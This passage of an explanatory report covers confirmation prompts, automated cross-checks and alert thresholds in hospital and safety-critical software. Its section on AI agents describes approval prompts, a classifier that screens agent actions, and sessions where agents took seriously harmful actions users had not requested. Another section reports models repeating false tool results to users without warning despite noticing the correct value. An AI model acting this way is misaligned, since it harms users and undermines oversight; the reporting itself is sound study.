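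Clinicians looked at the window for an average of 4.2 seconds, longer than they had to. They averaged 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds otherwise. Noticing a wrong name seems to take less than a second longer than confirming a right one, so a much longer delay would probably waste time.

Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or about 1,300 confirmation windows at 4.2 seconds each. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the windows took each doctor an average of 2.1 minutes a shift.

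It is harder to say whether preventing a near miss is worth 1.5 hours of physicians' time. Clinicians correct these errors themselves within minutes, so preventing one saves very little. The window is worthwhile only if it also stops errors that would have reached a patient. Suppose it stops one such error for every 20 near misses, a ratio made up for illustration. Each serious error prevented would then take 30 physician-hours, and the window would save time only in hospitals that lose more than 30 staff-hours to the average serious error.

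We can't conclude from these studies that a delay works better than a plain click. Green's 30% and Adelman's 16% come from different hospitals, and only Adelman's study was randomized. To test the effect of the delay, a trial would have to give some clinicians a confirmation window with the delay and others the same window without it.

### Previewing the consequence

A confirmation window can fail even when the user reads every word, if its wording fits both the right action and the wrong one. On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false warning of a ballistic missile to phones, radios and televisions across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the early findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks.

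At 8:05 that morning, a supervisor started an unannounced drill by phoning the officers on duty and playing a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it departed from the script for drills and included the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer opened the alert software, which listed test and live alert templates in the same menu, and chose a live one. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

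The confirmation window in Hawaii's alert software used the same words for tests and live alerts and didn't show the text of the message, so an officer would have answered yes whether they meant to send a test or warn the public. A window that read "Send a LIVE missile warning to every phone in Hawaii" would have shown the officer which one they were about to send. Wiley found that other agencies commonly put live alerts behind a separate log-in or in a separate application, and that other alert software distinguished the two with colours and watermarks. In Senate testimony in April 2018, FCC official Nicole McGinnis recommended separate test and live environments and clearer prompts (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

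But a clearer window might not have stopped this alert. In a written statement, the officer reported hearing "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believing that the attack was real. The officer refused to speak to the investigators, so in January they could not judge whether this was true. The final report also described the officer as believing the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018). If the officer did believe this, they meant to send a live alert and would have confirmed any accurate preview of it.

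A second person could have stopped the false missile warning, because the other officers on duty had heard "exercise" and knew it was a drill. At the time, one person could send a missile warning alone. The agency now requires two officers to validate every alert and test.

The agency also had no quick way to correct the mistake. It cancelled the alert five minutes after sending it, which stopped further transmission but did not recall messages already on people's phones. A correction went out over the same systems 38 minutes after the false alert. The agency has since written a template for such corrections. When an action can't be undone, a designer can at least prepare the correction in advance.

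### Removing the conditions for the slip

All these steps take the user's time on every decision. A designer can sometimes avoid this by changing whatever makes the wrong choice look like the right one. Newborns often have no first name yet, so a hospital's list may show Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones one below the other. Adelman's group tested names that include the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson, in a 50-bed intensive care unit for newborns. Columbia University reports that the odds of a near miss fell by 36%. The study compared the unit before and after the change, without a control group. Since 2019, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns.

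A photograph of the patient at the top of the record has a similar purpose. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied about 2.6 million orders and found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed a photograph. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) studied a children's hospital system and found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event when there was a photograph, after adjusting for differences in the patient, the clinician and the circumstances of the order. Neither study shows that the photograph caused the whole difference. Patients who stay longer may be more likely to have a photograph, and their doctors may also know them better. A photograph will also help less when the two patients look alike,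 as brothers might.

A passive display can prevent errors without interrupting clinicians. In *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019) studied a visual aid in the ordering screen that helped clinicians avoid repeating an order by accident. Unintentional duplicates fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for radiology, but did not change significantly for medicines. A hospital therefore can't assume that a display that works for laboratory tests will also work for medicines.

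Some changes of this kind sound sensible but don't work. Clinicians in one 2013 study blamed most wrong-patient orders on interruptions, saying they had switched to another record to deal with something urgent and forgotten to switch back. To prevent this, a set of American safety guides recommended in 2016 that clinicians have only one record open at a time, but there was little evidence for any particular limit. In *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders*, Kannampallil, Manning and colleagues (2017) observed that hospitals often relied on anecdotes or their own preferences when setting one.

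Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested a limit of one open patient record in a trial of 3,356 clinicians. They randomly assigned 1,669 to the limit and allowed the other 1,687 up to four open records. Over almost 4.5 million order sessions, the two groups had nearly the same rate of wrong-patient orders. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups* gives the rates as 88 and 91 per 100,000 sessions.

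The trial tested a rule about how many records clinicians may open, which differs slightly from testing the effect of having several open, because someone allowed four may still open one at a time. But hospitals have to decide on the rule, and this trial gives them no reason to impose the limit. One possible explanation for the result is that a doctor limited to one record has to close it and search for the next patient after every interruption, which gives her another chance to pick the wrong name.

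*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* reports that some clinicians worked around the limit by using a colleague's log-in. This puts the wrong clinician's name on an order, which makes later errors harder to trace. The updated safety guide no longer recommends the limit.

| Design | Type of study | Effect on wrong-patient orders |
|---|---|---|
| One click to verify the patient | Randomized trial (Adelman and colleagues) | 16% lower |
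| Typing initials, sex and age | Same trial | 40% lower |
| Window with a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, with a comparison group (Green and colleagues) | 30% lower, then 24.8% lower after two years |
| Distinct names for newborns | Before and after (Columbia University) | 36% lower |
| Patient's photograph | Observational (Rzewnicki and colleagues) | 40% lower |
| Limit of one open record | Randomized trial (Adelman and colleagues) | No reduction |

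Distinct names and photographs appear to prevent about as many errors as typing, without adding a step to each order. The evidence for them is weaker, but they need less justification because they take so little of the clinician's time. A hospital could reasonably start with them and add typing where a wrong-patient order would be especially dangerous, such as in chemotherapy. It would then need to measure how many more errors typing prevents, since the names and photographs may already prevent the slips that typing would catch.

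### How quickly repetition weakens attention

The most direct experiments on habituation come from computer security. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure people's brain activity as they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped dramatically after only the second exposure, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. EEJournal's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015) reports a large overall drop after 13 exposures.

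The researchers also designed a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. People habituated to it less than to an ordinary warning, both in the brain scans and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements. These studies were small. *From Warning to Wallpaper* describes a brain-imaging experiment of this kind with 25 participants.

The brain usually processes a familiar image with less effort, and a person may still recognize it well, so a drop in brain activity does not prove that people will miss something important. A single session in a scanner also can't show what happens over weeks of ordinary use, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues repeated the imaging over five days in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. Attention to the warnings fell within a day and partly recovered overnight. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance,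 held people's attention better.

*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added eye tracking and a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. Users obeyed the warnings much less often by the end, but among those who saw polymorphic warnings, obedience fell more slowly and remained high. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports the benefit as 20% more adherence. The field experiment is stronger evidence than the scans because it measured what people did. But obeying a security warning means backing out, whereas most confirmation windows appear when the user is right to continue. For these windows, the useful measure is how many wrong decisions the user catches.

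Green's window lost only about a sixth of its effect in two years, which seems much better than a substantial decline in three weeks. The studies measured different things, so the comparison is loose, but it may have helped that the clinicians had a particular patient in mind to compare with the name on the screen, and that the name changed from one patient to the next. A security warning that repeats the same general advice gives the user nothing to compare. A designer may therefore gain more by enlarging the part of the message that changes and removing standard text than by changing colours. Moving the name around the window could make it slower to find.

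### Approval prompts in AI agents

Some AI agents ask a person to approve each step of a task. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it asked for approval of every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A long task can therefore produce dozens of prompts.

Prompts to approve an agent's command are harder to answer well than a window showing a patient's name. The doctor knows which child she meant to treat, so she may notice a wrong name at once. A programmer may not have had a particular command in mind, and has to work out what the agent's command would do. The confirmation step therefore has to catch someone else's bad decision, and it is poorly suited to that.

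Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic considers this a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan is easier than a command to compare with what the user wanted, but people may also reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of checking.

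An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

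The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so professionals protecting their own code might do better. But professionals also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A new design would therefore often not be replacing careful human review of every command.

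Anthropic's response was "auto mode", in which a classifier built on a second AI model, rather than the user, checks the riskier actions. Read-only actions skip this check, and so do edits within the project's files, because programmers can review and reverse them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

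In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, and independent researchers would have to repeat these tests before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

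In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

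Under manual approval, the user had a chance to see such an action before it ran. In auto mode she doesn't see it, and she may take the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. A designer can build this review into the software by reserving approval prompts for a short list of irreversible actions and stating exactly what each action will do, such as which database it will delete.

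## Building automated checks for missing, outdated and conflicting information

A cross-check can catch outdated or mistyped inputs that a confirmation step would miss, but the designer first has to specify testable conditions for flagging an input as suspect.

### Six conditions to test for

| Condition | Test | Typical false flag |
|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | The field is empty or holds a filler such as 0 | A toddler's record has no smoking history |
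| A record is too old | The time since the measurement exceeds the limit for that field | An adult's height from six years ago |
| Two sources disagree | The difference exceeds a set tolerance | Weights from before and after dialysis |
| A value is implausible | It falls outside the usual range for the patient's age | A child who really is very large |
| The case is unlike the model's data | It is further from the training cases than 99% of ordinary cases are | A scan from a new machine that the model reads correctly |
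| The model's confidence is low | Its estimated chance of being right is below a threshold | A hard case that the model gets right |

An empty allergy field can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so the form needs a separate entry for "none known". Without it, a check for missing information will either flag every patient who has no allergies or miss every patient who wasn't asked.

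The age limit for a stored value should depend on how fast that value changes. A blood group stays the same for life, but a potassium level can change within hours. The software also has to calculate age from the day of the measurement, because a note written today may repeat last year's weight. Military target lists need age limits too, and the outdated target record at Minab in Iran is an example of why.

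Checks that compare too few details raise false flags. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, some reported that software flagged opioids as duplicates when they were for different phases of treatment, such as recovery from anaesthesia and the later hospital stay. Comparing the times of the orders as well as the drugs would avoid many of these flags. Physicians also reported real duplicates that the software missed, and a standard order screen that accepted dangerously high doses for newborns. A dose range for adults can't catch those doses, so the test for implausible values needs a separate range for each age group.

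The test for unfamiliar cases produces some false flags by design. If the limit is the distance that 99% of ordinary cases stay within, the software will flag the other 1% even when nothing is wrong.

### Checking one record step by step

Suppose that the feverish child from the earlier example is three years old, and that the software finds these inputs when the doctor orders paracetamol:

| Input | Value | Source | Date |
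|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 33 kg | Nurse at triage | Today, 9:40 |
| Weight | 33 kg | Pharmacy system, from the triage record | Today, 9:41 |
| Weight | 14.6 kg | Scale at a clinic | Eight weeks ago |
| Age | 3 years | Birth record | Permanent |
| Last dose of paracetamol | Blank | None | None |

The software first traces each value to its source and date. The weight in the pharmacy record came from the triage record, so the software sets it aside as a copy. This leaves two measurements that different people took on different scales.

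Next, the software checks how old the values are. The hospital might prohibit calculating a three-year-old's dose from a weight measured more than four weeks ago. The clinic's weight is too old for that, but children grow slowly enough that it can still reveal a large error in today's weight. The designer therefore needs one age limit for using a value to calculate a dose and a longer one for comparing it with another value.

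The check then compares the two weights and finds that today's is 2.26 times the clinic's, far outside a tolerance of, say, 15%. To classify the conflict, the software tests whether a common mistake would explain it. A misplaced decimal point would make the true weight 3.3 kilograms, which doesn't match the clinic's figure. A weight entered in pounds would make it 15.0 kilograms, within 3% of the clinic's figure, so the wrong unit is the most likely explanation.

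The software can now proceed, ask or halt. It should proceed if the conflict doesn't affect the decision. If the nurse had typed 15, for example, the two weights would have given doses of 225 and 219 milligrams, which are practically the same. It should ask the user when they can settle the conflict quickly. It should halt if settling the conflict takes new information and a wrong guess could do serious harm. This would be the case if the medicine was for chemotherapy, the weights were 14.6 and 22 kilograms, and no common mistake explained the gap. The consequences of errors and delays determine where to draw these lines.

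The software should ask the doctor: "Today's weight is 33 kg, but it was 14.6 kg eight weeks ago. Was today's weight in pounds (33 lb = 15.0 kg)?" The doctor can change the weight to 15.0 kilograms, keep 33, or have someone weigh the child again. The same window should ask when the child last had paracetamol, because a parent may have given some at home. If the doctor changes the weight to 15.0 kilograms, the software recalculates the dose as 225 milligrams once both questions are answered. It also has to correct the weight in the triage record and the pharmacy's copy, or the next order will use 33 kilograms again.

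Software can also resolve conflicts by a fixed rule. *Data Fusion*, a tutorial on combining databases (Dong and Naumann, 2009), lists several such rules, including taking the latest value, the average, the majority's value or the value from a preferred source. Here the latest value is 33 kilograms, which is also the majority's value by two to one, and the average is 26.9. Preferring the clinic's scale would work for this child, but it would give too high a dose to one who had lost weight since the visit. The list also includes escalation, which passes the conflicting values to someone else to resolve.

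### Why copies do not confirm each other

The majority vote failed because it counted one measurement twice. Suppose staff record a wrong weight 2% of the time. If a second person weighs the child independently, with the same error rate, and two wrong weights match one time in ten, both will record the same wrong weight in 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004 of cases. Both will be right in about 0.96 of cases, so matching weights are wrong about once in 24,000. If the second weight is copied from the first, the two always match and are wrong once in 50, as often as a single weight.

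*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) gives an example of five databases with entries on five researchers. Only one database is right about all five researchers. Two others copied from a third, so choosing the most common value for each researcher gives the third database's wrong value in three of the five cases.

Without a record of who copied from whom, shared mistakes are the best clue that one source copied another. Accurate sources agree because they report the same facts, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes models that use shared false values to calculate the probability that one source copied from another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) mentions patterns that are harder to detect, such as several sources copying from one original, or a chain in which each source copies from the one before. A hospital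 can avoid this guesswork by giving every measurement an identifier that stays with it in every copy. The check can then count different identifiers instead of counting matching values.

Much of the text in medical records is copied. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine wrote between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a note by a different author, so a diagnosis that appears in two doctors' notes may have come from only one of them.

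The count leaves out paraphrases, so it probably understates the copying, although some of the matches may come from shared templates. Most copied text is presumably correct, and clinicians copy it to keep important facts visible. But copying also spreads errors, and Steinkamp and colleagues warn that an error can be copied so many times that nobody can correct every instance.

### Alerts for medicines without a matching diagnosis

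Indication alerts check whether a medicine fits the patient's recorded diagnoses. For example, if a doctor orders metformin, a diabetes medicine, for a patient with no diabetes on record, either the record is incomplete or the doctor has picked the wrong medicine or the wrong patient. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* describes an early version, used at a hospital in Illinois, which suggested diagnoses that would fit the medicine. The doctor could add one to the record, ignore the alert or cancel the order.

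*Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* (Lambert, 2022) reports on two larger trials, at NewYork-Presbyterian and at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois. The alert interrupted the doctor at Northwestern and added a required field to the order form in New York. The researchers compared the 33 weeks before the alerts with the 65 weeks after, and did not randomize doctors or patients.

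| Events per 100,000 orders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis added to the record | 19,873 | 65,325 |
| Order abandoned, then placed for another patient | 156 | 276 |
| Order abandoned, then replaced by a similarly named medicine | 280 | 373 |

The records clearly became more complete, but the evidence that wrong orders fell is much weaker. Lambert counts each abandoned order as an error that the doctor caught, yet estimates that only about 25% of abandoned orders of the wrong-patient kind are confirmed errors. If that share also applies to the increase in these abandoned orders, the alerts helped doctors catch about 30 more wrong-patient orders per 100,000. Nobody has measured the share for the wrong-medicine kind.

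The alerts did not significantly change the rate of signed orders that doctors cancelled and placed again for another patient, the measure Adelman's group used. They may still have had an effect. Such events were so rare, at about 13 per 100,000 orders, that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to a rise of half. The rate also covers every order for the study medicines, and only about 13% of those orders set off an alert. Similar events with the wrong medicine declined slowly in the weeks after the alerts began.

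Clinicians who reviewed charts judged 88% of the diagnoses added in New York and 90% of those added at Northwestern to be accurate. By that measure, about 5,000 of the additional 45,000 diagnoses per 100,000 orders are wrong. Some are probably harmless, but a doctor who adds "diabetes" just to get past the alert also stops it from appearing for the next mistaken metformin order. The roughly 40,000 correct diagnoses make other checks more reliable, so the alerts may well be worthwhile for completing the record.

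The alerts are much less efficient at detecting wrong medicines. Lambert cites earlier work by the same group that found 176 intercepted wrong-medicine errors among 127,458 orders with an alert, or one in about 720. Northwestern reduced the burden by leaving out refills, emergency departments and medicines that the patient had taken before. Its alerts appeared on 4.8% of completed orders for the study medicines, compared with 27.5% and 35.6% at two of the New York hospitals.

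### Estimating a model's chance of error

Indication alerts apply a fixed rule, but a recommendation may also come from a statistical model whose chance of error varies from case to case. Most of these models give a probability with each answer. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 900 of 1,000 answers given a probability of 90% are correct. Designers test calibration on cases with known answers. If the probabilities are too high, they can often correct them by rescaling the model's scores.

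A calibrated model can still be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. In an automated check, the probabilities also have to separate likely errors from the rest.

If they do, the software can abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold, as in selective prediction. A higher threshold lowers the error rate among the answers but leaves more cases for the user, as in this invented test on 1,000 cases:

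| Minimum confidence | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 70% | 850 | 38 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 600 | 9 | 1.5% |
| 97% | 350 | 2 | 0.6% |

Each increase in the threshold catches fewer errors per case reviewed. A threshold of 70% sends the user 150 cases, of which the model would have gotten 42 (28%) wrong. Raising it to 90% sends another 250 cases, of which 29 (12%) would have been wrong. The last increase sends another 250 and catches seven errors (3%). A designer should use these shares to weigh the effort of a review against the harm of an error, instead of choosing whichever threshold gives the lowest error rate.

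### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. Suppose a model gives probabilities for three causes of a cough, and a hospital wants sets that contain the true cause at least 80% of the time. For each of nine past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed, the hospital calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause. From lowest to highest, the scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.

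The hospital uses the eighth score, 0.60, as its limit. For a new patient, the set includes every cause with a score of 0.60 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

| Probabilities for the new patient | Causes in the set | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | One | Recommends it |
| 0.52, 0.43, 0.05 | Two | Asks the doctor to decide between them |
| 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 | None | Leaves the case to the doctor |

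If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, her score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In eight of those places it is no higher than the limit, so her set has an 8/10 probability of containing the true cause. In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate of α, the limit is the score in place (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, but a poor model produces larger and less useful sets. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

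The guarantee applies to all the sets together, so single answers can be wrong more often. Suppose the target is 90% and the software produces 1,000 sets, 700 with one answer and 300 with several. About 100 sets will miss the right answer. If all the larger sets contain it, all the misses are among the 700 single answers, an error rate of about 14%. A designer who lets single answers through without review should measure their error rate separately.

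### When the data shift

The counting argument fails if new patients differ from past ones. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease, using sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. On patients from a different database, the sets contained it only 22 to 25% of the time. Two of the models still gave a single answer in at least 99% of cases, so their output looked decisive even though about three-quarters of their answers were wrong.

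Other failures are milder. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, coverage on a new group of pancreatic cancer patients reached only about 85% against a target of 95%, and correcting for the shift didn't raise it to the target. Conformal prediction can still be useful when the data shift. *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction* describes a lymphoma model that misclassified 129 of 789 samples from a new dataset, and conformal prediction flagged 112 of those errors as uncertain.

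*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that coverage can also fail when only the mix of cases changes. In a hypothetical example, a model's sets contain the right answer for 92% of patients with mild disease and 52% of those with severe disease. If 5% of patients have severe disease, overall coverage is 90%, which makes the poor coverage of severe cases easy to overlook. If 18% have severe disease, overall coverage falls to 85%. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* found a similar pattern in a model for diabetic eye disease. Severe cases made up about 5% of one dataset and 18% of another, and in the second dataset coverage fell furthest below its target for severe disease. A hospital should therefore check coverage separately for the patients whom an error would harm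 most.

A sudden rise in abstentions can reveal a shift before anyone knows the right answers. *The dashboard says “perfect”* tested models that detect attacks on computer networks, again with a target of 90%. A model built on 2017 data covered only 15% of cases from 2018, but it abstained on 84% of them, far more than usual, and 98% of the answers it did give were right. A model built on 2018 data and tested on 2017 data abstained on 54% of cases, and only 42% of its remaining answers were right. A jump in abstentions is a good reason to investigate, but the operator can't tell from it whether the remaining answers are safe.

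The kidney models would not have triggered this alarm, because they almost never abstained. An operator also has to regularly compare a sample of answers with the true outcomes.

The usual remedy is to recalculate the limit from local cases. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did this with 1,000 images from a new dataset and tested the result on another 1,000. With targets of 95%, 90% and 80%, the sets contained the right answer 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% of the time. A hospital that does this needs experts to label the first 1,000 images, and it has to repeat the work whenever its patients or equipment change.

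### Language models as cross-checkers

Much of a medical record is free text, which fixed rules handle badly. A large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) could detect a conflict between a discharge letter that reads "warfarin stopped" and a medicine list that still includes warfarin, then prompt the doctor to confirm which is right. However, a model used to check another model may make the same errors.

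In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Shared errors limit how much a vote among models can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one.

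Language models also often accept false results from other software. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that 14 models received from web searches and other tools. When the false search results were plausible, the models repeated them in 68% of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a search, they adopted the false answer 56% of the time. In a smaller test of four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, this happened in 33 to 40% of cases. Some models questioned the result in their reasoning and mentioned the correct value, but still gave the user the false one without a warning. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that stronger models deferred more to a prediction tool, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

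A false assurance can do more damage than a false alarm. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in code, with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely listed a necessary safety check as present, and others falsely listed one as missing. One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. For two other models, detection fell by 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations, because they prompted the models to look for the supposedly missing check, which the models usually found.

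Deepseek-chat missed most of the false assurances mainly because it didn't check them against the code. In its reviews, it disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to compare each claim with the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In a hospital, the equivalent of a false assurance is a message such as "no interactions found" from a drug database that is missing one of the patient's medicines.

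Telling the model to be careful is an unreliable remedy. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a gain that could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, raised the rate from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved by half as much, which could also have been chance. Instructions to verify worked better for Yang and colleagues, whose models adopted fewer false results from all three tools. The tasks were different, but the failed replication is a good reason to test any such instruction on new cases before relying on it.

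The software should also tell the model and the user what each check covered. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the evidence described something physically impossible, and none of 11 models flagged it. Some had used a verification tool that compared only the times of events, and treated a pass as proof that nothing was wrong. "Times match; locations not checked" would have been more accurate than "verified".

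A model can also refer too many cases to people. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small language models the results of four programs that classify network traffic. On 300 cases where the programs disagreed although nobody had tampered with them, one model referred 63% to a human analyst. A simple vote weighted toward the more reliable programs was right at least 99% of the time, so nearly all of those referrals were unnecessary.

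Zhang then made some of the programs give the same wrong answer. With three of the four wrong, a majority vote was always wrong, and the language models alone were right at most 13% of the time. Adding an independent check, which compared the raw traffic with known examples, raised this to between 84 and 88%. A fixed rule with the same check did as well or better unless three programs were wrong. The check alone was right in every case, so it accounts for most of the improvement. When Zhang made it less reliable, the combined system made the same errors. A designer could therefore let a fixed rule decide when to interrupt the doctor, and use the language model to find conflicts in free text and word the question.

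## Setting flag thresholds and avoiding alert fatigue

Most cross-checks produce a number, such as the difference between two weights, and the designer has to decide how large it must be before the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more wrong orders but also flags more correct ones. The threshold also affects how carefully doctors read each flag, which can matter more than how many errors the check detects.

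### Why most flags are false

A check can flag a wrong order (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss) or flag a correct order (a false flag). In the invented hospital, 100 of the 100,000 monthly orders are wrong. Suppose a sensitive check flags 90% of the wrong orders and 5% of the correct ones. It produces 90 hits and 4,995 false flags (5% of the 99,900 correct orders). Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 1.8%, even though it classifies 95% of all orders correctly.

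A stricter check might flag only 70% of the wrong orders but just 0.5% of the correct ones. The table compares the two checks. We assume that doctors heed, or properly look into, 20% of the sensitive check's flags and 80% of the strict check's. We also assume that they correct every wrong order whose flag they heed.

| | Sensitive check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 90 | 70 |
| Misses | 10 | 30 |
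| False flags | 4,995 | about 500 |
| All flags | 5,085 | about 570 |
| Flag precision | 1.8% | 12% |
| Flags heeded (assumed) | 20% | 80% |
| Errors prevented | 18 | 56 |

Precision depends on both the check and how common errors are. In a clinic where 5% of orders are wrong, about 49% of the sensitive check's flags would be right. If a vendor tested the same check on equal numbers of right and wrong orders, about 95% would be. A hospital therefore has to calculate precision with its own error rate, because the vendor's figure could be more than 50 times too high. Even with the strict check, seven of every eight flags are false. To make half of them right, the designer would have to cut the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.07% without losing any hits.

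The sensitive check raises 4,515 more flags than the strict one and detects 20 more errors, or one for every 226 extra flags. The extra flags still save more time than they take. At one minute each, they use about 75 staff-hours, but if doctors heed 20% of them, they prevent four errors and save 400 staff-hours. The case for the strict check therefore depends on whether extra flags make doctors less attentive to the others.

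The strict check can prevent more errors even if that effect is smaller than the table assumes. It has 70 hits and the sensitive check has 90, so doctors would need to heed its flags at least 1.29 times as often. If they heed 20% of the sensitive check's flags, they would need to heed about 26% of the strict check's.

### Laboratory experiments on false alarms

Psychologists call alert fatigue from false alarms the "cry-wolf" effect, which Shlomo Breznitz described in 1984. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) summarize two 1995 experiments on what share of alarms must be right to avoid it. Getty and others found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were right, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and others tested sets of alarms in which 25%, 50% or 75% were right, and most people responded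 to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were right.

This habit, called probability matching, is inefficient. If 80% of alarms are right, someone who follows them all will be right 80% of the time. Someone who follows a random 80% of them will be right only 68% of the time, because they ignore some true alarms and follow some false ones.

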